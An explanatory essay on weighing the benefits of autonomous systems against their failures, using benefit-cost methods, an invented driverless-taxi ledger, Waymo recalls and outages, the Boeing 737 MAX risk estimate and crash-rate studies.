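# Weighing the Benefits of Autonomous Systems Against Their Failures

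## What is weighed when an autonomous system is put into use?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling each step. Examples include a driverless taxi, the autopilot that holds an airliner at its altitude, and an AI agent, a program that works through a job on a computer by choosing its own next action. Before such a system goes into use, a regulator, a city or the company that built it has to judge whether its benefits are worth its occasional failures. The usual method comes from benefit-cost analysis, which governments apply to new roads and safety rules.

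A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong, with its own cause, frequency and consequences. Misjudging a cyclist's path is one failure mode of a driverless taxi, and stopping dead outside a fire station is another. Exposure is how much people use the system, for example in miles driven or tasks done. To find the expected harm, an analyst multiplies the probability of each failure mode by its severity, meaning the harm it does when it happens, and adds up the results. Suppose that on each trip a delivery robot has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage and a one in a million chance of causing $10 million. Each failure mode adds $10 of expected harm, so the expected harm is $20 per trip, or $20 million over a million trips.

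That figure means little unless it is compared with what would happen if the system were not used. A driverless taxi fleet that kills one person a year looks bad, but less so if the drivers it replaces would have killed two. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a guide for applicants for freight and highway grants, calls this baseline "no build". Applicants must include in it any changes that would happen anyway, but must not assume that somebody will make the same improvement later. For a driverless fleet, that means crediting human drivers with the better automatic brakes their cars will have by the time the fleet is in use.

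The rule is to put the system into use if

net benefit = benefits − costs − expected harm

is above zero, where each term is the difference between the world with the system and the comparator, and if no alternative has a higher net benefit. When the system does less harm than the comparator, the last term is negative, and subtracting it adds to the total. The alternatives include starting a year later, starting with fifty cars instead of two thousand, and choosing a different remedy altogether, such as more buses. It is easy to stop once the total comes out above zero, but a project can beat doing nothing and still be a poor choice.

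OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, guidance from the White House budget office, recommends comparing net benefits rather than ratios of benefit to cost, because ratios don't reflect scale. A $1 million scheme that returns $3 million has a ratio of 3, twice that of a $100 million scheme that returns $150 million, but the larger scheme leaves society $50 million better off and the smaller one only $2 million.

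### Where the money values come from

Adding deaths to minutes requires a common unit, which in practice is money. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr made an early attempt, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, to weigh accidental deaths against the benefits of technology. He proposed to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already took, on the premise that society had found acceptable balances "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps" and that accident records would therefore reveal them. Starr plotted the risk of death against the benefit for activities such as mining, driving and flying. The risk people accepted seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, and to be far larger for activities they chose freely.

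The curve did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would go with about 3.5 times the risk. The involuntary curve rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no benefit figure. Without that point, the best fit was a sixth power, so doubling the benefit would go with 64 times the risk. Otway and Cohen also showed that the benefit figures depended on the method used. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

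Better data would not have made the inference sound, though. People make their choices with imperfect information, as Otway and Cohen pointed out, and their attitudes may shift when technology changes society quickly. Even a perfect record of what people have put up with would not show what they ought to accept, because they may have had no safer option or no say. Starr seems to have seen this. Writing from UCLA in 1970 to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised the paper in a newspaper column, Starr denied any attempt "to establish or advocate social value criteria" and described the aim as an account of the historical balance.

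Agencies now price risk more narrowly, by what people would pay for a small reduction in it. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes the ideal as a kind of ballot in which each household writes down the most it would pay for a safety programme, and the sum is the programme's benefit. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The March 2026 revision of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) also gives $14.2 million as the current US figure, for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million in 2012 dollars.

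VSL is a price for small changes in risk across many people, not for a known person's life. Economists estimate it largely from wages, since riskier jobs tend to pay more, so it shares some of the problems of Starr's method. Pay doesn't always rise with risk. Otway and Cohen noted that larger coal mines generally paid better than smaller ones, even though the smaller mines had more accidents. VSL is still more defensible than Starr's curve, because it covers only how much people would pay for a little more safety, not how much risk is acceptable overall.

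The US Department of Transportation also puts a dollar value on time, at $21.80 for an hour of local personal travel. In its worked example, seven people have died in ten years at a railway crossing. Separating the road from the track would prevent further deaths, a benefit worth 0.7 × $13.7 million (the VSL in 2024 dollars), or $9.59 million a year. Sparing 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait would be worth about $403,000 more a year.

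Those benefits arrive over a decade, while the $50 million cost comes at the start. Discounting makes them comparable by dividing an amount that arrives *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At the 7% rate that the Department prescribes, with 2024 as the base year, the discounted cost is $40.8 million and ten years of discounted benefits total $57.3 million, so the project passes.

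The choice of discount rate is partly political. Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for weighing regulations, used 7% and 3% in its 2003 version and a uniform 2% in its 2023 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the budget office rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the older one. California's transport model uses 4%, according to the state's transport department (Caltrans, 2026). These differences have a large effect on how much benefits and harms count when they are years away. At 7%, a death prevented ten years from now counts for about half of one prevented today, and at 2% for about four-fifths.

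Another convention, the Kaldor-Hicks test, lets an analyst add one person's gain to another person's loss. EPA (2024), the US environmental regulator, identifies it as the basis of benefit-cost analysis. A project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. A scheme that brings shareholders $10 million and costs bus drivers $9 million passes. In the basic method a dollar counts the same for everyone, but some analysts apply distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it.

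### A ledger for one city

Suppose a city is considering whether to allow 2,000 driverless taxis. All the figures here are invented. The fleet would drive 100 million miles a year on 20 million trips, replacing the same mileage driven by people in cabs and their own cars. Average human drivers would cause 1.2 deaths and 80 injuries over that distance, and the fleet would cause 0.6 deaths and 40 injuries. Each rider would save 45 seconds a trip. People who cannot drive would make 300,000 trips a year that they cannot make now, each worth $10 to them beyond the fare.

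On the other side, stalled taxis would block streets 17,500 times a year, about 48 times a day, and each blockage would hold up 100 people for 12 minutes. Two thousand cab drivers would lose their jobs, and each would go without 1,000 hours' pay before finding other work.

The table uses federal values for lives and time, in 2024 dollars. The driver's wage of $28.74 an hour is Caltrans's figure for truck drivers in California. The values for an injury and a new trip are invented (a real analysis would also give a broken wrist and a spinal injury different severity weights). The job losses fall at the start, and everything else recurs for ten years and is discounted at 7%.

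| Entry | Yearly change against the average driver | Value per unit | Ten-year total, average driver ($ million) | Ten-year total, sober driver ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.6 fewer | $13.7 million | +57.7 | +19.2 |
| Injuries | 40 fewer | $150,000 | +42.1 | +21.1 |
| Riders' time | 250,000 hours saved | $21.80 | +38.3 | +38.3 |
| Access for people who cannot drive | 300,000 new trips | $10 | +21.1 | +21.1 |
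| Blocked streets | 350,000 hours lost | $21.80 | −53.6 | −53.6 |
| Driving jobs | 2 million paid hours lost, once | $28.74 | −57.5 | −57.5 |
| Net benefit (rounded) | | | +48.2 | −11.4 |

Compared with the average driver, the fleet has a net benefit of $48.2 million, but only because of the deaths it is expected to prevent. Without that benefit the total would be about $9.6 million below zero, while removing any other single gain would leave it positive. The result therefore depends on preventing six deaths over ten years, in a city that may have millions of people, and the council has to estimate that number in advance.

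The figures in the same column pass the Kaldor-Hicks test. The gains come to $159.2 million and the losses to $111.1 million, so the winners could fully compensate the drivers and the people stuck behind stalled taxis, although the test doesn't require them to.

Two of the assumptions are questionable. One is that the fleet costs as much per mile as the cars it replaces, because sensors and remote staff use up what drivers' wages used to cost. The ledger therefore has no row for running costs. A difference of ten cents a mile would be worth $70.2 million over the ten years, which is more than the row for deaths, and a council that argued only about crashes could miss it.

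The jobs row is also open to dispute because the US Department of Transportation does not let applicants count job creation as a benefit, and leaves it to a separate study of economic impact. By the same logic, a strict analyst might leave out job losses. That seems right when work merely passes from one person to another, since the second worker gains what the first loses, but wrong when a driver sits idle for six months, since nobody else gains that time. The row counts only the idle time, but it probably overstates the loss because free time is worth something to the driver.

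### Changing the comparator

Drunk drivers raise the average death and injury rates for human drivers. Suppose that sober drivers would cause 0.8 deaths and 60 injuries over the same 100 million miles. Compared with them, the unchanged taxi fleet prevents 0.2 deaths and 20 injuries a year, and its net benefit drops to minus $11.4 million.

Which figure the city should use depends on whose driving the fleet would replace. Taxis that mostly carry people home from bars at two in the morning replace driving that is worse than average, so the gain would be larger than the ledger shows. Taxis that mostly take fares from professional drivers at noon replace sober driving, so the city should compare the fleet with sober drivers. That comparison is also right if the city is about to end drunk driving by other means, because that improvement would come anyway. Otherwise it gives the wrong count of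 how many people will live, though someone might still prefer it as a standard for machines, on the ground that a machine deserves no credit for not drinking.

With the sober comparator, the result is close enough to zero for the discount rate to change its sign. At 2%, the rate in the 2023 circular, the same column comes to plus $1.4 million. A lower rate favours the fleet because the job losses are immediate, while the benefits build up slowly.

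Better public transport changes the answer in another way, because the city could put its effort there instead. Suppose the city could run more buses in their own lanes for ten years, at a discounted cost of $110 million. Each year the buses would prevent 0.4 deaths and 30 injuries, save 300,000 hours and give people who cannot drive 800,000 new trips. At the same unit values, those benefits come to $172.2 million, for a net benefit of $62.2 million. The taxi fleet still has a net benefit of $48.2 million over the average driver, but it now fails the rule because the buses' net benefit is $14 million higher. If the city could have both, it would need to work out how much the taxis add once the buses are running and there are fewer car trips to replace.

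The buses lead only if the disputed jobs row is included. Without it, the fleet's net benefit compared with the average driver rises to $105.6 million, well above that of the buses. The council's choice between taxis and buses would therefore depend largely on how it counts six months of a cab driver's unemployment.

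## Why can fewer accidents still mean more harm?

The city's ledger assumed that driverless taxis would halve deaths and injuries together. In practice the two can move apart. An accident rate, the number of accidents per mile or per task, can't show this, because a scraped bumper and a fatal collision each count as one accident. The total depends on three quantities:

harm = exposure × accident rate × average severity

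A system can cut the accident rate and still do more harm if exposure or severity rises enough.

Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over 300 million miles, and 0.4% of those crashes kill one person each, so four people die. A driverless fleet covers the same distance with 500 crashes, but 1.2% of them kill one person each, so six people die. The fleet crashes half as often, but its crashes are three times as likely to be fatal, so deaths rise by half. That could happen if the software were very good at avoiding bumps in slow traffic but worse than people at handling some rare situation on a fast road.

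### Weighting the injuries

Harm includes injuries as well as deaths. To combine the two, the US Department of Transportation treats each injury as a fraction of a death. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) lists the fractions, which range from 0.003 of the value of a statistical life (VSL) for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one. The table applies them to the invented fleet, with two guesses about what happens to the people who survive.

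| Injury | Fraction of VSL | Human drivers | Fleet, all injuries halved | Fleet, worst injuries up by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Death | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Total, in equivalent deaths | | 10.3 | 9.1 | 11.4 |

If every kind of non-fatal injury halves along with the crashes, the weighted total falls by 11%, even though two more people die. If severe and critical injuries instead rise by half, as deaths do, the total rises by 11%. The second case is probably more realistic, since whatever makes crashes deadlier should also leave more survivors badly hurt. But an analyst who has only the numbers of crashes and deaths can't tell which case applies.

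The same fractions show that the city's ledger was rough, because it valued every injury at $150,000. In the same 2024 dollars, a minor injury comes to about $41,000 and a moderate one to about $644,000, so the flat figure is reasonable only if most of the injuries are minor. FMCSA also includes medical bills, lost work, damage and delay, and estimates an average cost of $15.2 million for a fatal truck or bus crash and $49,000 for one in which nobody is hurt. A fleet could therefore prevent 300 injury-free collisions, cause one extra fatal crash and still slightly increase the total cost of crashes.

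### More miles

A system that is 10% safer per mile causes 0.9 times the harm per mile, so total harm returns to its old level once travel grows by about 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). In general, travel growth of *c*/(1 − *c*) cancels a cut of *c* in harm per mile. If a system is 50% safer, travel would have to double to cancel the gain. A fleet like Waymo's, whose measured crash rates are far below those of human drivers, would therefore have to add a great deal of travel to cancel its safety gain.

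Driverless taxis could add car travel, because some riders would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars drive empty between fares. New trips benefit the people who make them, and the city counted that benefit in its ledger. The crashes on those trips belong in the ledger too, because they would not have happened without the taxis.

Waymo's published mileage shows how fast exposure is growing, but not whether robotaxis add traffic. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026, and that its mileage in Austin had nearly doubled in six months. The totals don't show how many of those miles replaced a private car, how many replaced a bus or a walk, and how many nobody would otherwise have driven. To find out, a researcher would need to know what each rider would have done instead and how far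 the cars travel empty.

Waymo's robotaxi competitors don't share their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so researchers can't calculate a meaningful crash rate for them.

### A list of scenarios

The formula's reliance on average severity is a weakness because very different risks can have the same average. The delivery robot's two failure modes, for example, added the same expected harm per trip. A small company could pay for an occasional $10,000 accident out of its revenue, but a single $10 million accident might bankrupt it.

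Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that keeps such cases apart. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}

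Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and preferred "probability *and* consequence". An analyst can still multiply and add at the end. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to do this for automated driving. Engineers use recorded traffic to estimate how often each scenario occurs, simulate it to find the chance of a crash and the likely injuries, multiply the three figures, and add up the results over all the conditions in which the system is meant to work. This method applies the harm formula to each scenario separately, so it shows which scenarios the harm comes from.

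No list of scenarios is complete, and critics of nuclear risk studies said they would never trust an analysis for that reason. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the list is also incomplete for every alternative, including doing nothing. They suggested adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from experience, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That seems right, but the probability should start higher for a new machine than for human drivers. People have been crashing cars for more than a century, so few kinds of human error are still unknown, while a new machine may fail in ways nobody has seen.

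### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately and for different reasons, such as being drunk or looking at a phone. Copies of one program tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Engineers call a single fault that affects many copies at once a common-cause failure.

Suppose each of 2,000 taxis has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down each day. If the breakdowns are independent, about two taxis stop each day, and more than ten stop on the same day only about once in 330 years. If all the breakdowns come from one shared fault, no taxis stop on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 2,000 stop on the other day. Both cases average two breakdowns a day, but a city that can easily tow two taxis can't tow 2,000 at once.

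Waymo's school-bus recall shows how one software fault can affect many cars at once. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and the company deployed it widely in mid-September. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive past it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, states that all 3,067 vehicles running the software had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

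A regulator can also infer more from one incident when cars share a fault. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a single incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. One human driver passing a school bus is much weaker evidence of what other drivers do.

Shared software also helps with repairs. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent a correction to every vehicle between 5 and 17 November. No authority could retrain 3,067 human drivers in 12 days. But the August release had spread the fault the same way, so the ability to update every car quickly is also a risk. A company can reduce that risk by sending each release to a few cars first, but this delays any safety fix for the other cars.

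The correction didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus and that the Waymo had been the first to stop. The result was the same as in the autumn, but this time a person made the mistake, so correcting the software fault would not have prevented it.

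In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Both statements can be true, because citations also depend on where there are cameras and police. The absence of citations is therefore weaker evidence that the recall worked than a count of how often the cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it.

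Sometimes there is no quick repair. Later that month Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. California could not lower the cars' accident rate on its freeways, so it had already cut exposure there to zero by barring them.

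### The power cut in San Francisco

Cars can also fail together when the software works as its designers intended. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer, which usually comes quickly. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

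A backlog of this kind grows fast. If 50 workers each answer one request a minute, they can keep up with 40 requests a minute indefinitely. At 80 a minute, 1,800 requests are waiting after an hour, and a new one will wait 36 minutes. Each car's caution makes sense for one car, but together the cars block the street.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The requests began to pile up at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

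The worst few stops matter more than the average one. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking the road for firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how many remote workers the company has for each car. The city would need that figure to estimate the next backlog.

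None of this involved a crash, so none of it raised Waymo's accident rate. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) also describes the problems riders had when their cars froze mid-journey. Waymo tells riders in a car that can't continue to stay seated with their belts on, though they may get out if they judge it best. A rider stuck in a lane of traffic on a dark street loses time at least, and may be frightened or in danger. A full count of the harm would include this, along with the delay to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

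Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads that people need in an earthquake, flood or fire. Because the same event stops the cars and sends out the ambulances, multiplying the average chance of a blocked street by the average harm of one gives too low a figure. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also observed that some robotaxis were trapped behind others, and that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard to arrange if the company's system treats each car as independent. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests from its cars and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

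### One accident with a hundred deaths

Engineers draw a frequency-number curve to show how rare disasters and frequent small accidents contribute to a risk. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis gives how many accidents a year kill *N* people or more. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to build one by ordering the scenarios by severity, then adding up their frequencies starting from the worst. They reprint an example from a US study of reactor safety, with separate curves for air crashes and dam failures. Both axes usually rise in powers of ten, since otherwise the rare disasters would be too close to zero to see.

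Suppose one system has 100 accidents a year that each kill one person, and another has one accident a year that kills 100. The first system's curve is at 100 for *N* = 1 and at zero for anything higher. The second system's curve stays at one accident a year from *N* = 1 to *N* = 100. Adding up a curve's height at every value of *N* gives the expected deaths per year, which is 100 for both systems. The curves still differ, and a regulator has to decide whether that matters.

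Some people would count the single large accident as worse. One way to do so is to give an accident with *N* deaths a weight of *N* to the power 1.2 instead of *N*, so that an accident that kills 100 people counts as about 251 deaths. A regulator who applied that weight consistently would rather prevent one such accident than 250 separate deaths. That choice would let 150 more people die to avoid a disaster, which is hard to justify to the families of the 250.

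There are better reasons to worry about large accidents, though they don't require giving each death more weight. A hundred casualties at once can fill a city's hospitals, so that other patients die too, and the analyst can count those deaths among the accident's consequences. A large accident can also reveal a fault that every other copy of the machine shares, in which case another accident may soon follow. Estimates for rare disasters are less reliable because there are few past cases to check them against, which is a reason to use a cautious probability. Once the analysis includes these considerations, it seems right to count each death equally, at least for accidents on this scale. A catastrophe that threatened humanity's survival would raise further questions.

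### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS was designed to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally. Eight days later the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond.

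The FAA then estimated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was, and its analysts took the result to a review board on 11 December. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports the estimate. Without a fix, even with the directive in force, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet that the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The death estimate included five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

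The 737 MAX kept flying while the FAA waited for a fix that it expected Boeing to have by July 2019. In the meantime Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387. At a February briefing by the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, the committee's leaders heard the Lion Air crash described as a "one-off". On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after this second crash.

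Rough arithmetic may help explain how an estimate of 15 crashes could seem compatible with letting the aircraft keep flying. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. From the start of December to the end of July, 387 aircraft would accumulate about 260 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash before the fix would then be about one in 37, and the expected number of deaths would be about five. At $10.5 million each, the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2018, those deaths come to $55 million, or about $141,000 per aircraft. An airline would probably lose more than that by parking a new jet for eight months.

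But the FAA's estimated crash rate was far too low. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the MAX had been in service for only 17 months and the fleet numbered about 240. Even if all 240 had flown from the first day, they would have accumulated 340 aircraft-years, and at the FAA's rate the chance of a crash in that time was under 4%. The FAA's directive was a partial answer, since it was meant to make pilots more likely to respond correctly in future, but the Ethiopian crash showed how little it had achieved. By then there had been two crashes in at most about 480 aircraft-years, roughly 40 times the estimated rate. If the FAA had assumed that each aircraft would fly for only 15 years, the actual rate would still have been about 20 times its estimate.

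The committee puts much of the blame on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. One of Boeing's test pilots had failed to react quickly enough in a simulator. If the estimate scales in proportion to the pilot failure rate, a rate of one in ten would have meant 150 crashes and 29,000 deaths, and no one would have called that risk tolerable. The pilots' mistakes were also likely to have a common cause, because Boeing had removed MCAS from the flight manual and any pilot facing the fault for the first time had little guidance.

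The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen the estimate. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, testified that the agency hadn't known the root cause of the first crash at the time. He later wrote that when the FAA issued its directive, it had already determined that MCAS needed a design change.

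Even an accurate 30-year total would have been the wrong basis for the FAA's decision, which was about what to do in the eight months before the fix. It could have grounded the 387 aircraft or at least stopped new ones from entering service. Many of the passengers would then have flown on older 737s, which did not have MCAS. It would therefore have been useful to compare the expected deaths on each kind of aircraft over those eight months, and to weigh the difference against the disadvantages of flying fewer people.

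## How good is the evidence that driverless cars do less harm than human drivers?

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for researchers to measure their crash rate directly, whereas the FAA had to estimate the 737 MAX's crash rate from assumptions about pilots and got it badly wrong. There is strong evidence that on city streets Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes, including crashes that seriously injure people, than human drivers would have had. They have probably been in fewer fatal crashes too, but that is much less certain. There is hardly any public evidence about other companies' cars.

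### How many miles without a death?

Although fatal crashes are common across a country, any one car is very rarely in one. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to reach one death. In their 2016 report for the research institute RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

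Suppose the chance of a death on any one mile is *p*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record is convincing only if a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have been unlikely to achieve it. At the usual 95% confidence level, "unlikely" means a chance of 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. With *p* at 1.09 per 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles.

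This distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, even if the driverless car was standing still when someone hit it. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which a fleet with the human death rate would reach after 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release, since 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, which would cover that distance in about 16 months. But it can drive that much only because it already carries the public, so the evidence about deaths comes after the decision to release the cars, which it would ideally have informed.

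### The insurers' study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, published an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

The main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different things. Federal rules at the time required companies to report almost any contact, including a parking-barrier arm coming down on a car. Human drivers often don't report a dented bumper, and about half of all US crashes are never reported to the police.

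The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records from Waymo and other companies, which left 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter of these, mostly because a person had been driving, the car was off the public road, or there was no crash that counted. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

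Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Both figures leave out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Per mile, Waymo's cars had about 68% fewer crashes (a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

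The gap varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, in about half a million miles. The mix of cities has little effect on the overall result. Over half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, and combining cities can mislead when Waymo and human drivers drive in different places, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of 67%.

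The judgement about calling the police matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes of any size, or 7.4 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate for police-reported crashes. Only 25 of them were clear enough for the researchers to answer "yes" rather than "maybe", or 0.5 per million miles, an eighth of the human rate. Neither rate is a fair comparison, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the coding. One check supports the coding, as reports across all companies mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

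### Rare crashes in a small sample

Fifty million miles is a small sample for less common kinds of crash. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had in the IIHS study with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
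| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | none given |

The cyclist figure is compatible with Waymo having anywhere from 62% fewer such crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether these cars are safe to cycle beside. The pedestrian figure looks better, but its interval also includes a higher rate than the human one.

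The same problem affects the evidence on deaths. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over the 222 billion miles, so at their rate Waymo would have been in about 1.1. Waymo was in none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a 33% chance (*e*^−1.1) of that result, and even a fleet with 2.7 times that rate would have had a 5% chance.

The injury result is firmer, though Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether anyone was hurt in seven of the 64 crashes. Even if someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's injury rate would be about 72% below human drivers' rate.

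### What Waymo's longer record adds

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers five times the distance. In June 2026 it reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had, in 220 million miles driven to the end of March. A September update, also covered in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, raised the reduction to 95% in 271 million miles. Waymo calculates that this means 55 fewer such crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is at least 85%.

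In the longer record, Waymo's cars had nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected, and seven that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected.

Waymo's cars reduce some types of crash more than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller reduction, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo hitting someone when it may have been partly at fault. In that crash, in January 2026, the Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before striking a child near a school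 in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to the NTSB.

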